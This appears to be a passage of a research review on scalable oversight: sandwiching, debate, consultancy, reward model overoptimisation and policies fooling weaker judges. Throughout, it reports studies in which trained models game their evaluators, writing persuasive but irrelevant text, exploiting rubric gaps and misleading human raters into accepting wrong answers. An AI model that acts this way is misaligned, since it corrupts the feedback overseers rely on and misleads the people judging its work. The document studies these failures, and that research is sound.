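A good score on hard tasks after supervision on easy ones has two possible explanations. The evaluator's advantage may extend beyond the tasks it was trained on, as the verification reading predicts. Or the policy may already be able to do the hard tasks and need only a little information about what people want, in which case the quality of the evaluator's judgment on those tasks hardly matters.

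Researchers can separate the evaluator's contribution from the policy's knowledge by keeping the policy's answers fixed. They would collect a set of answers to hard tasks, then let different evaluators choose among them. The baseline would be a method that uses no labels, such as majority vote. The ceiling would be an evaluator of the same size that was also trained on hard tasks. Since every evaluator would see the same answers, the policy's knowledge could not explain any difference in the evaluators' results.

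Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a trained verifier on fixed sets of answers to hard geometry problems. The correct answer was among 16 sampled solutions for 68.9% of the problems, but voting weighted by the verifier chose it for only 38.0%. About half of the verifier's training problems were hard, so a lack of hard examples does not explain the misses. To measure carry-over, researchers would also have to train a verifier without hard problems and run it on the same answers.

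Sun and colleagues' programming results give a rough check of whether an evaluator trained on easy problems also works on harder ones. They trained a 34B evaluator on introductory problems and had it pick one of 16 programs for each problem. On introductory problems, the evaluator's choice was right 30% of the time, compared with 19% for a random choice and 44% for a perfect one. On harder problems, of the kind used in job interviews, the evaluator's choice was right 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a random choice and 18.3% for a perfect one. The evaluator therefore achieved 44% of the possible improvement over random choice on the introductory problems and 42% on the harder ones. There was no evaluator trained on hard problems for comparison, and on the hardest group the evaluator's choices solved only 3 of 100 problems.

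For reinforcement learning, the corresponding control trains one policy on easy tasks only and another on easy and hard tasks. The same evaluator, trained on easy tasks, scores both. The difference between the two policies on hard tasks would measure how much the evaluator's judgments on those tasks contributed. Sun and colleagues' PPO runs are close to this control. The policy trained only on easy problems solved about 40 hard problems and the other solved about 42, but the second also received step-by-step rewards on the easy problems. With another algorithm, adding hard problems to the training lowered the score on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The evaluator probably did not cause most of that drop, since the score was only 12.2% when correct answers to the hard problems were also available.

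Another control uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are, according to the model, consistent and predictable from one another. Canavan and colleagues note that training on such labels can match training on correct ones when the training set is small. When this works as well as supervision on easy tasks, the policy needed little from its evaluator.

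The method fails when the model has no way to guess what people want. In one test, the preferred poems were those containing the word "sun", and the method did no better than chance. An arbitrary standard like this would be a good test of carry-over. If an evaluator learned it from easy cases and applied it correctly to hard ones, the standard could not have come from pretraining, though the skill needed to apply it might have.

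## Can people judge models that know more than they do?

The easy-to-hard experiments avoided judging hard answers by leaving them unlabeled. In practice, people who rate a model's answers often have to judge some that they could not have written or fully checked. Sandwiching experiments measure how well people do this, and they include real human errors, which are absent from weak-to-strong experiments that use small models as supervisors.

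### How a sandwiching experiment works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, using medical advice as an example. A language model was trained on more medical text than any doctor has read, including a great deal that is outdated or wrong. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it. They can question the model or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors check the advice only at the end. The non-experts succeed if the model does as well under their supervision as it would under the doctors'.

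The non-experts also need good reason to believe that they have succeeded. Once a model knows more than every expert, no expert can check the result, so people have to be able to tell for themselves whether an oversight method is working. Sandwiching lets researchers find out how often people misjudge whether a method is working while experts can still catch the mistakes.

### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. To simplify it, they let people talk to the model but not retrain it, and used answer keys instead of experts. The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had already trained it with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, ranging from high-school to professional level. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question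 about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each task's group, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so knew or read too much to count as non-experts. The table gives the accuracy of the others. The model's best result came from reasoning through each question 20 times and using a reward model to pick the most promising attempt.

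| Task | People alone | Model asked directly | Model's best result | People with the model | Weighted vote of people with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% | 78% |
| Timed reading | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% | 86% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result on both tasks, as the verification reading predicts. They had learned useful ways to question it. Some reset the conversation and asked about each answer separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the reading task, they asked for quotes and then looked for them in the story.

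Participants were less good at knowing when they were right. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. Even when their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made the claims sound plausible.

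### Deferring to the model

The gain on exam questions could come simply from people copying the model when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score 55%. If they copy a model that is right on 65% of the questions they don't know, they will score 79%, which is better than either could do alone, without judging any of the model's answers.

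Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found that on exam questions, people sent the model 4.5 messages on average when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it wasn't. A second dataset showed the same pattern, but the reading task did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. The message counts are only suggestive evidence for this, because people probably also ask more about hard questions.

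The researchers then tested people who knew little about the subject. In their first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was, talked to an AI model and then gave new probabilities. The researchers told them the model was usually, but not always, right. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each person saw, so anyone who always copied it would score 75%.

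Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have been right more often if they had copied the model's answers. Their own first answers did little to limit their trust in the model. They gave its answer a probability of about 53% before the conversation and 81% afterward. Their confidence in its answer rose somewhat less when the model was wrong. With the average shift, someone who started at 50% would have moved to 82% when the model was right and to 69% when it was wrong.

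Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Reading them did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This is promising for debate, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The second study gave people more time and let them check facts. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list may simply have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would be useful.

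Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied widely, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study. This suggests that GPT-4's answers added little to what people could find out on their own, though the group was too small to show that seeing the answer made anyone worse.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias: people expect the model to be right, and when they find support for any of its claims, they trust the whole answer more. Another possibility is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong also had misleading evidence online. The researchers could test this by having more people research those questions without seeing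 GPT-4's answer.

### A stricter test than RLHF needs

People who check a model that is usually right can easily do more harm than good. On questions with two possible answers, the effect of their checking is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) · c − p · d

Here p is the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and d the share of its right answers that they overturn. For people to improve on a model that is right 75% of the time, c has to be more than three times d. At 98% accuracy, c has to be more than 49 times d.

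RLHF needs evaluators to favor right answers over wrong ones, but they can be less accurate than the model. Suppose people accept 85% of a model's right answers and reject 30% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, they will judge about 71% of its answers correctly, the same as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. By the formula used earlier for AI verifiers, a + b − 1, right answers would still earn 0.85 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones. Training on these people's verdicts could therefore improve the model at first, but such a small margin could disappear quickly once the model learned to make its wrong answers more convincing.

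The study is therefore weaker evidence against RLHF than it first appears. It suggests that ordinary people can't reliably correct a more knowledgeable model by talking to it, but they trusted the model less when it was wrong, so their feedback may still be useful.

### Debate and consultancy

Other researchers have tried more structured kinds of help. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They normally make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it does no better than guessing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

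*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters and consultants could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Language model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

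Khan and colleagues also generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters. The consultants became more persuasive mainly when defending wrong answers. In a debate, the side with the right answer gained more from this selection, perhaps because it could quote passages that contradicted its opponent.

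However, these judges lacked information rather than ability. Khan and colleagues note that the method also relied on verified quotes. Without them, a debater could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges that were less able as well as less informed. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and several weaker models served as judges, on nine tasks including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the source text. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. Much of Khan and colleagues' gain therefore probably came from giving judges facts they lacked rather than from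 helping them follow reasoning beyond their ability.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This is closer to RLHF, where nobody tells the model to argue for a wrong answer. The judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. If their verdicts had been the reward, training would have reinforced the model's wrong answers as much as its right ones. In the equivalent debate, judges accepted slightly fewer of the model's right choices but rejected many more of its wrong ones.

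### Judges who start out wrong

A judge who holds a false belief may be harder to help than one who knows nothing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. They chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, for example, that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

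Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with consultancy was 51% before and 49% after. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. They could have gained nine points just by abandoning their false beliefs and guessing, whereas the consultancy group could not have gained this way. Still, 58% is better than guessing, and the debate group reached it on subjects they knew little about.

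Results with AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no particular starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop could be due to chance. They cite work by Elasky and colleagues (2026) in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That may be why people gained more from debate here than models that already knew most of the answers.

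### People know what they want

Even a very capable model may not know what a particular person wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. A model breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply that they don't know or don't care. The model then writes the full specification, which is scored by the share of the user's requirements it meets.

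With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method scored 55%, compared with 36% after an open-ended conversation. The study reports this as a 54% improvement. But a Gemini coding tool that asked the user nothing scored 46%, which suggests that much of the gap came from the conversation's poor result. The method did best with GPT-5, scoring 67%, compared with 50% for conversation and 48% for a coding tool. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat the coding tool by only two points.

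Another language model, which had the full list of requirements, simulated most users in this study. The only real non-expert worked through ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. The approach is sensible because choosing between options is easier than writing a specification, but the study provides little evidence about people who are unsure what they want or misunderstand the options.

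### When the experts are wrong

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and such experts are getting harder to find. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working on its own with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the experts rechecked them and found that the model was right and their own solutions contained subtle errors.

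If those first verdicts had been used as rewards, training would have penalized correct physics, even though the evaluators were specialists judging problems from their own fields and no one was trying to deceive them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a similar problem in six leading physics benchmarks, where scores rose substantially after reviewers corrected grading errors and fixed or removed flawed questions.

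The experts did recognize the right answer once they looked again, which supports the verification reading. But they had a clear reason to look again, because the model's number differed from theirs. When a model writes a better research plan than an expert would, the expert has no mismatched number to check. Even careful checking can also add mistakes when the model is 98% accurate, because an expert who wrongly rejected 5% of its right answers would make more mistakes than someone who accepted everything.

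### Advantages of their own and borrowed ones

People judge a model using what they already know, what they can look up and what they want. They can also get help from the model they are overseeing, for example when it explains its answer or argues against another copy of itself. Researchers can measure how much this help adds by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised people's accuracy 28 points above what they could achieve alone, which accounted for most of their advantage over guessing. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people with only a search engine did about as well as those who also saw the model's answer, so seeing the answer added almost nothing.

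People's advantage from knowing things a model doesn't shrinks as models learn more of what people know. People can also catch errors from the way a model behaves, but they can lose this advantage if the behavior changes, even if their own abilities stay the same. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, many of the people who overruled a wrong answer had noticed the model contradicting itself. That method would fail with a model that was wrong without contradicting itself, or one that was good at hiding its mistakes. Debate gives a second model an incentive to point out errors, but this helps only if the judge can follow the objection.

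The people who rated answers for early systems such as InstructGPT didn't have AI debates to read, so their advantage as evaluators must have come mostly from their own abilities. Better results with AI help are therefore weak evidence about why RLHF worked for those systems, though they suggest ways to keep it working for longer.

Most of these studies, including those by Bowman, Recchia, Khan, Kenton, Carro and their colleagues, also didn't train the overseen model on the judgments they recorded. Zhou, Xi and colleagues did train the model that asks the questions, rewarding it when simulated users said "don't care" less often, and the average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. But that reward measured whether the questions were relevant, and the users did not have to judge whether any answer was correct. Khan and colleagues came closer to RLHF when they selected the most convincing of several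 arguments for their consultants. This selection alone made judges less accurate, and a model trained to convince its raters could search much further for convincing arguments.

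## What happens when a model is trained to please a weaker judge?

Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to bad answers that its judge scores highly. The most direct test of the evaluator-advantage explanation is therefore to train a policy on a weak judge's scores and measure the true quality of its answers with gold labels available to neither the policy nor the judge.

These experiments can also show whether a judge's advantage lies in being more capable than the policy, as the capability reading assumes, or in its own accuracy. If it is accuracy, a poor judge would fail even with a weak policy, and a good one could keep working after the policy becomes more capable than the judge.

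### When a weak judge only slows progress

The mildest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to a question and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Suppose true quality and the judge's scores both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that on average:

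true quality of the chosen answer = ρ × highest of the N scores

In the proof, true quality equals ρ · score + √(1 − ρ²) · noise, where the noise is independent of the scores. The judge chooses by score alone, so the noise in the chosen answer averages zero.

The highest of 10 scores averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. A perfect judge gains these full amounts, while a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains half, 0.77 and 1.62. The weaker judge needs about 570 answers to match what a perfect judge gets from 10. This is inefficient but harmless, since choosing from more answers always raises true quality a little further. If all evaluators erred in this way, RLHF would get slower as policies improved, but it would never make them worse.

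Real judges do not follow the formula closely, because correlation measures how well a judge scores all the answers, while selection depends on how well it ranks the few at the top. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, on short computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 got only 32% of a perfect judge's gain when choosing from 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code did much better than the formula predicts. With a correlation of only 0.12, they got 74% of the possible gain from 32 candidates.

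In the smallest test, letting the judge choose from more candidates eventually made its choices worse. There were only 1,296 possible programs, and the judge scored them by surface features without running them. The true quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 for a random pick. Choosing programs by running them reached a quality of 0.83.

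### Overoptimization

This kind of decline is called overoptimization. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfit model has learned from data that is too narrow and does badly on new examples, while an overoptimized policy has relied too heavily on an imperfect signal. Lambert shows an example from 2022 in which researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

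Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies from the GPT-3 family against the small reward models and used the large one to measure true quality. It rose at first, then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. With reinforcement learning, the curve followed this formula:

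gain in true quality = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a sets how fast quality rises early on, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks when log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so quality peaked at a larger d. If a is 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about d = 2.7 to about d = 20.

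Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, for the same reason that best-of-N selection is harmless in the simple model. They mainly attribute the decline to reward models learning a pattern that holds in their training data but fails beyond it. For instance, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the length at which the pattern held.

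Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both trained against a reward model with only 12 million. The larger policy started out better and gained less. True quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, even though the larger policy was 500 times the reward model's size and the smaller one 100 times. If the evaluator's capability relative to the policy were decisive, the larger policy should have peaked sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for more capable ones.

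How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality, which is roughly:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log M))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and σ the spread in quality among the answers. In the tests, models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, although the tests covered only selecting or reweighting answers, not reinforcement learning. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Extending this safe range takes many more comparisons, since going from a thousand to a million doubles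 the useful K but raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. Whether training counts as gentle therefore depends on the evaluator, which makes it harder to tell whether RLHF works because training is gentle or because of the evaluator.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the judge's lead from its accuracy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems. The judges were eight ready-made models from four families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and the policy's reward was based on how strongly the judge leaned toward "yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Training did not penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model.

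Wang measured the judge's skill by its AUC (area under the curve). If you take one correct and one wrong answer from the policy at random, the AUC is the probability that the judge gives the correct one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The capability gap is then:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the answers of the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 0.33, so the gap was 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.873 on the answers of the larger policy, whose accuracy was 0.61, so the gap was 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48 (1.49 with Wang's unrounded figures). The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead over its policy, although the 7-billion-parameter judge was slightly more accurate.

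Wang measured how badly a policy had fooled its judge by tracking the share of wrong answers the judge accepted. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% later, the policy has covered half the distance to complete failure, where the judge accepts every wrong answer. The policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached this halfway point after about 26 training steps (about 1,700 answers, at 64 per step). The policy paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90 steps, or 3.5 times as long. That ratio is somewhat inflated because the 7-billion-parameter judge leveled off just short of the halfway point on average. At 30% of the distance, the ratio was 2.6. In a second comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge that was further behind its policy again failed sooner, after 19 steps instead of 37.

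Policies tended to end up fooling more accurate judges less. Across the twelve pairings, how deeply the judge was fooled had a correlation of −0.69 with its AUC and −0.30 with the gap, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero. The larger judge in each family held up better, but size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller policy, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters went 37% of the way to complete failure in the Qwen family, 67% in the Llama family and 85% in the OLMo family.

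The statistical evidence is weaker than these comparisons suggest. For a given policy, the formula subtracts the same number from every judge's score, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order. Only the difference between the two policies can separate the effect of the gap from that of the AUC, and Wang says twelve pairings are too few to do so formally. The formula also subtracts a measure of how well the policy produces answers from a measure of how well the judge evaluates them, so a gap of zero does not mean that the two are equally able.

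Wang paired four of the judges with both policies, which allows a simpler comparison. Each judge had a smaller lead over the larger policy, so the capability reading predicts that the larger policy would fool it sooner. At the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy took longer to fool three of the judges and about as long to fool the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the halfway point, the larger policy did fool the Qwen judge sooner, after 90 steps instead of about 190, but this result rests on few runs and disappears at the 0.3 threshold.

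None of the policies became measurably better at mathematics. Their average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judges accepted more and more of their answers. With the weakest OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%, and by then the judge accepted almost every answer. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary ones, written fluently but with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error. The policies did not need unusual tricks, because these judges had accepted many such answers from the start.

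Wang also trained both policies with rewards for correct answers, to check whether the judges had caused the poor results. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is only weak evidence about them. The judges are still the likely reason that its accuracy collapsed in some pairings.

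Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, which had 1.5 billion. It was no easier to fool than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, reaching the 0.3 threshold after 18 steps instead of 17. But it was nearly as able as the policy, solving 58.5% of the problems itself compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a newer model family and used a different prompt format, and the policies fooled both judges almost completely, which left little room for a difference to show. The comparison therefore neither supports nor rules out an effect of the gap in ability between judge and policy.

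### A policy that overtakes its judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a better test of a weaker judge. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces human raters, to train a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started out solving slightly fewer.

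The policy trained only on the judge's verdicts reached 72.6% accuracy, about six points above the judge's own score, while a policy trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. The first policy's accuracy then declined even as its reward kept rising. The judge could therefore guide the policy past the judge's own ability, as the verification reading predicts, but only briefly. Some of the improvement may also reflect ability the policy already had, since it came from a stronger model than the judge did.

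Training the policy shortened the judge's written evaluations from about 3,000 words to 500 and made them more superficial, even though nobody retrained the judge. By then, many of the policy's answers contained persuasive text unrelated to the mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to fool it faster. This result fits either account, because weakening a judge lowers both its accuracy and its lead.

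Another of their experiments comes close to measuring the evaluator's advantage as defined. The researchers instructed the policy to give wrong answers, then trained it on the judge's verdicts as before. It soon stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at a level similar to the ordinary policy's. At that stage, the policy gained more reward by solving problems than by misleading the judge, even though it had been told to give wrong answers. This advantage disappeared with further training.

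The study's main purpose was to test a remedy, a form of debate in which a second copy of the policy criticized each solution before the judge decided. This critic received a higher reward when the judge rated the solution lower. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer with debate, and the policy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between the peaks of judge-only training and training on correct answers. Earlier studies had mostly tested debate without training the debaters.

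Some of debate's added stability may come from slower training, because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. When criticisms had no length limit, the critic also won almost every time by writing more, so debate replaced one way of fooling the judge with another until the researchers capped criticisms at 150 words or fewer.

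The policy exploited the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of evaluating one, because factors other than correctness swayed the judge's choice. This side result is worrying for RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons.

### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Unlike mathematics problems, much of what people ask of a language model has no correct answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. The policies and judges all came from the Qwen3 family. For the gold label, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes for stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of stories.

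Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judges were already larger than the policy. With judges that gave only a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating, which works like a chess rating, of 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

Accuracy on a fixed test, however, did not predict which judge would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet the policies they trained had a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The fixed test used stories written by people, whereas during training the judge compared stories written by a policy that was changing in response to its verdicts.

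Wang's result that accurate judges hold up better therefore cannot be a general rule about accuracy measured in advance. However, Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge by different methods, and the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared some of the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is about chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy began with the same line, so the gold model may itself have been rewarding something other than good writing.

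The study also provides the best evidence that the gap between policy and judge matters. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. But with a verdict-only judge of the same size, the largest policy improved almost to the end and got the highest rating in the study, so the size gap alone cannot explain why larger policies exposed the reasoning judge's faults sooner.

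Policy size made no difference in another study, on medical and scientific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge a rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer should contain. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the points that the judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

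Those results came from a 7-billion-parameter policy. In a repeat of the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving.

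Even training with the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. When strong models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those the policy had given before training. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly covered whether certain content was present, so a judge could apply them correctly and still reward worse answers. An evaluator in RLHF can therefore lose its advantage without making mistakes if its criteria miss part of what makes an answer good.

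### Human raters

Most of these experiments use a model as the judge, so they don't show whether people would be harder to fool. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. When the training reward was imperfect, the models learned to exploit human weaknesses and could persuade evaluators to accept wrong answers.

As a control, the researchers trained models only on whether their answers were correct or their programs passed every test. These models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often marked the answers "unsure". Human approval was therefore a poor guide to correctness, both when training improved approval and when it improved correctness. If the researchers had measured only approval,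 they could have concluded that training on correct answers had barely worked.

### Is it the judge's accuracy or its lead?

A better judge usually has both higher accuracy and a larger lead over the policy, so we can't learn which one matters by replacing the judge. We can learn more by keeping the same judge and changing the policy.

| Study | Same policy, better judge | Same judge, more capable policy |
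|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | True quality peaks later and higher | It peaks at almost the same distance from the starting model |
| Wang | Within a family, the policy fools the judge less deeply | It usually takes as long or longer to fool the judge |
| Raychev and colleagues | Larger judges mostly train better policies | Quality declines sooner with one type of judge but not with the other |
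| Mahmoud and colleagues | Wrongly credited points stop increasing | They increase by about the same amount |
| Kenton and colleagues | The policy takes longer to fool the judge | Not tested |

The right-hand column mostly counts against the idea that the judge's lead over its policy is the deciding factor, as does the contrast between Wang's study and that of Kenton and colleagues. Most of Wang's judges were larger than their policies, some by a factor of 15, but the policies still fooled them. Kenton and colleagues' judge still helped its policy improve for a while after falling behind it. The capability reading in its simple form rules out both results.

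But the policy's lead over its judge is connected to the judge's accuracy, which depends on whose answers it is judging. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, with one falling from 0.740 to 0.677. Zhou and colleagues found the same when they had models check one another's work. A policy that improves can therefore lower its judge's accuracy without optimizing against it. On this view, the lead matters because it lowers accuracy, which would explain why the lead predicts so little once accuracy is known.

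The evidence is mixed on whether RLHF has worked because training was gentle. Whenever researchers trained a model hard enough to exploit a fixed judge, there was some decline in quality or wasted effort, and stopping early would have avoided much of it. But Wang's weakest judges failed within 20 steps, and Raychev and colleagues got better stories when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The amount of optimization that is too much varies so widely between judges that gentle training can explain RLHF's success only if we also assume something about how good the evaluators were.

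Developers can also update the evaluator as the policy changes, which most of these experiments did not do. In another of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model cut true quality by 90%. When they kept retraining the reward model on the real results of 10% of the answers, true quality ended up six times as high. Human feedback can serve the same purpose only if people notice what is wrong with the new answers. To find out whether they do, developers would have to test people on answers from a policy trained to win their approval, since tests done before that training can rank evaluators in the wrong order.

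## Are the capability gaps that academics can afford large enough?

Most experiments that train a policy against a fixed judge use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a university group can afford. In many of them, the judge was at least as capable as the policy when training began. If RLHF fails only once a policy is far ahead of its evaluators, the evaluator's advantage could persist in these experiments just because the gap was too small. Whether the gap was large enough depends on how one measures it.

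### The same gaps on three scales

The usual estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

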